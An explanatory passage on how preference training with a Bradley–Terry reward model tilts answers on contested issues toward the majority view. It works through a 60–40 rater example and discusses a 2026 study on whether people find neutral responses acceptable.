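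Ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce neutral answers unless raters favour them. Suppose 60% of raters support one side of an issue and 40% the other, and everyone ranks their own side first, a neutral answer second and the opposing side last. A Bradley–Terry model trained on all the votes gives the majority's side a reward of 0.27, the neutral answer 0 and the minority's side −0.27. If the starting model writes all three equally often, a policy trained with τ = 1 gives the neutral answer 33% of the time. With τ = 0.1, it gives the neutral answer 6% of the time and the majority's side 93%.

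The votes in this example record only which response each person likes better, so they cannot show whether people would accept a neutral answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked about acceptability directly. Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts on locally contested topics, with three responses per prompt and three judges for each. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the responses were acceptable to two or more judges.

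That figure mostly reflects how often the participants said yes. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if each judge had an independent 65% chance of approving each response, about 80% of prompts would show the same pattern. The study is therefore weak evidence about cultural viewpoints, but it shows that people who have to pick a winner may also find the losing response acceptable.

A developer can use the same question to decide whether a neutral answer is worth giving. If raters split 60–40, each partisan answer satisfies everyone on its own side and 30% of the other, and 80% of each side accepts the neutral answer, then more raters accept the neutral answer (80%) than the majority's answer (72%). If most raters reject the neutral answer as evasive, the developer has a reason to let users choose. On questions of fact, a neutral answer is wrong when the evidence settles the matter.
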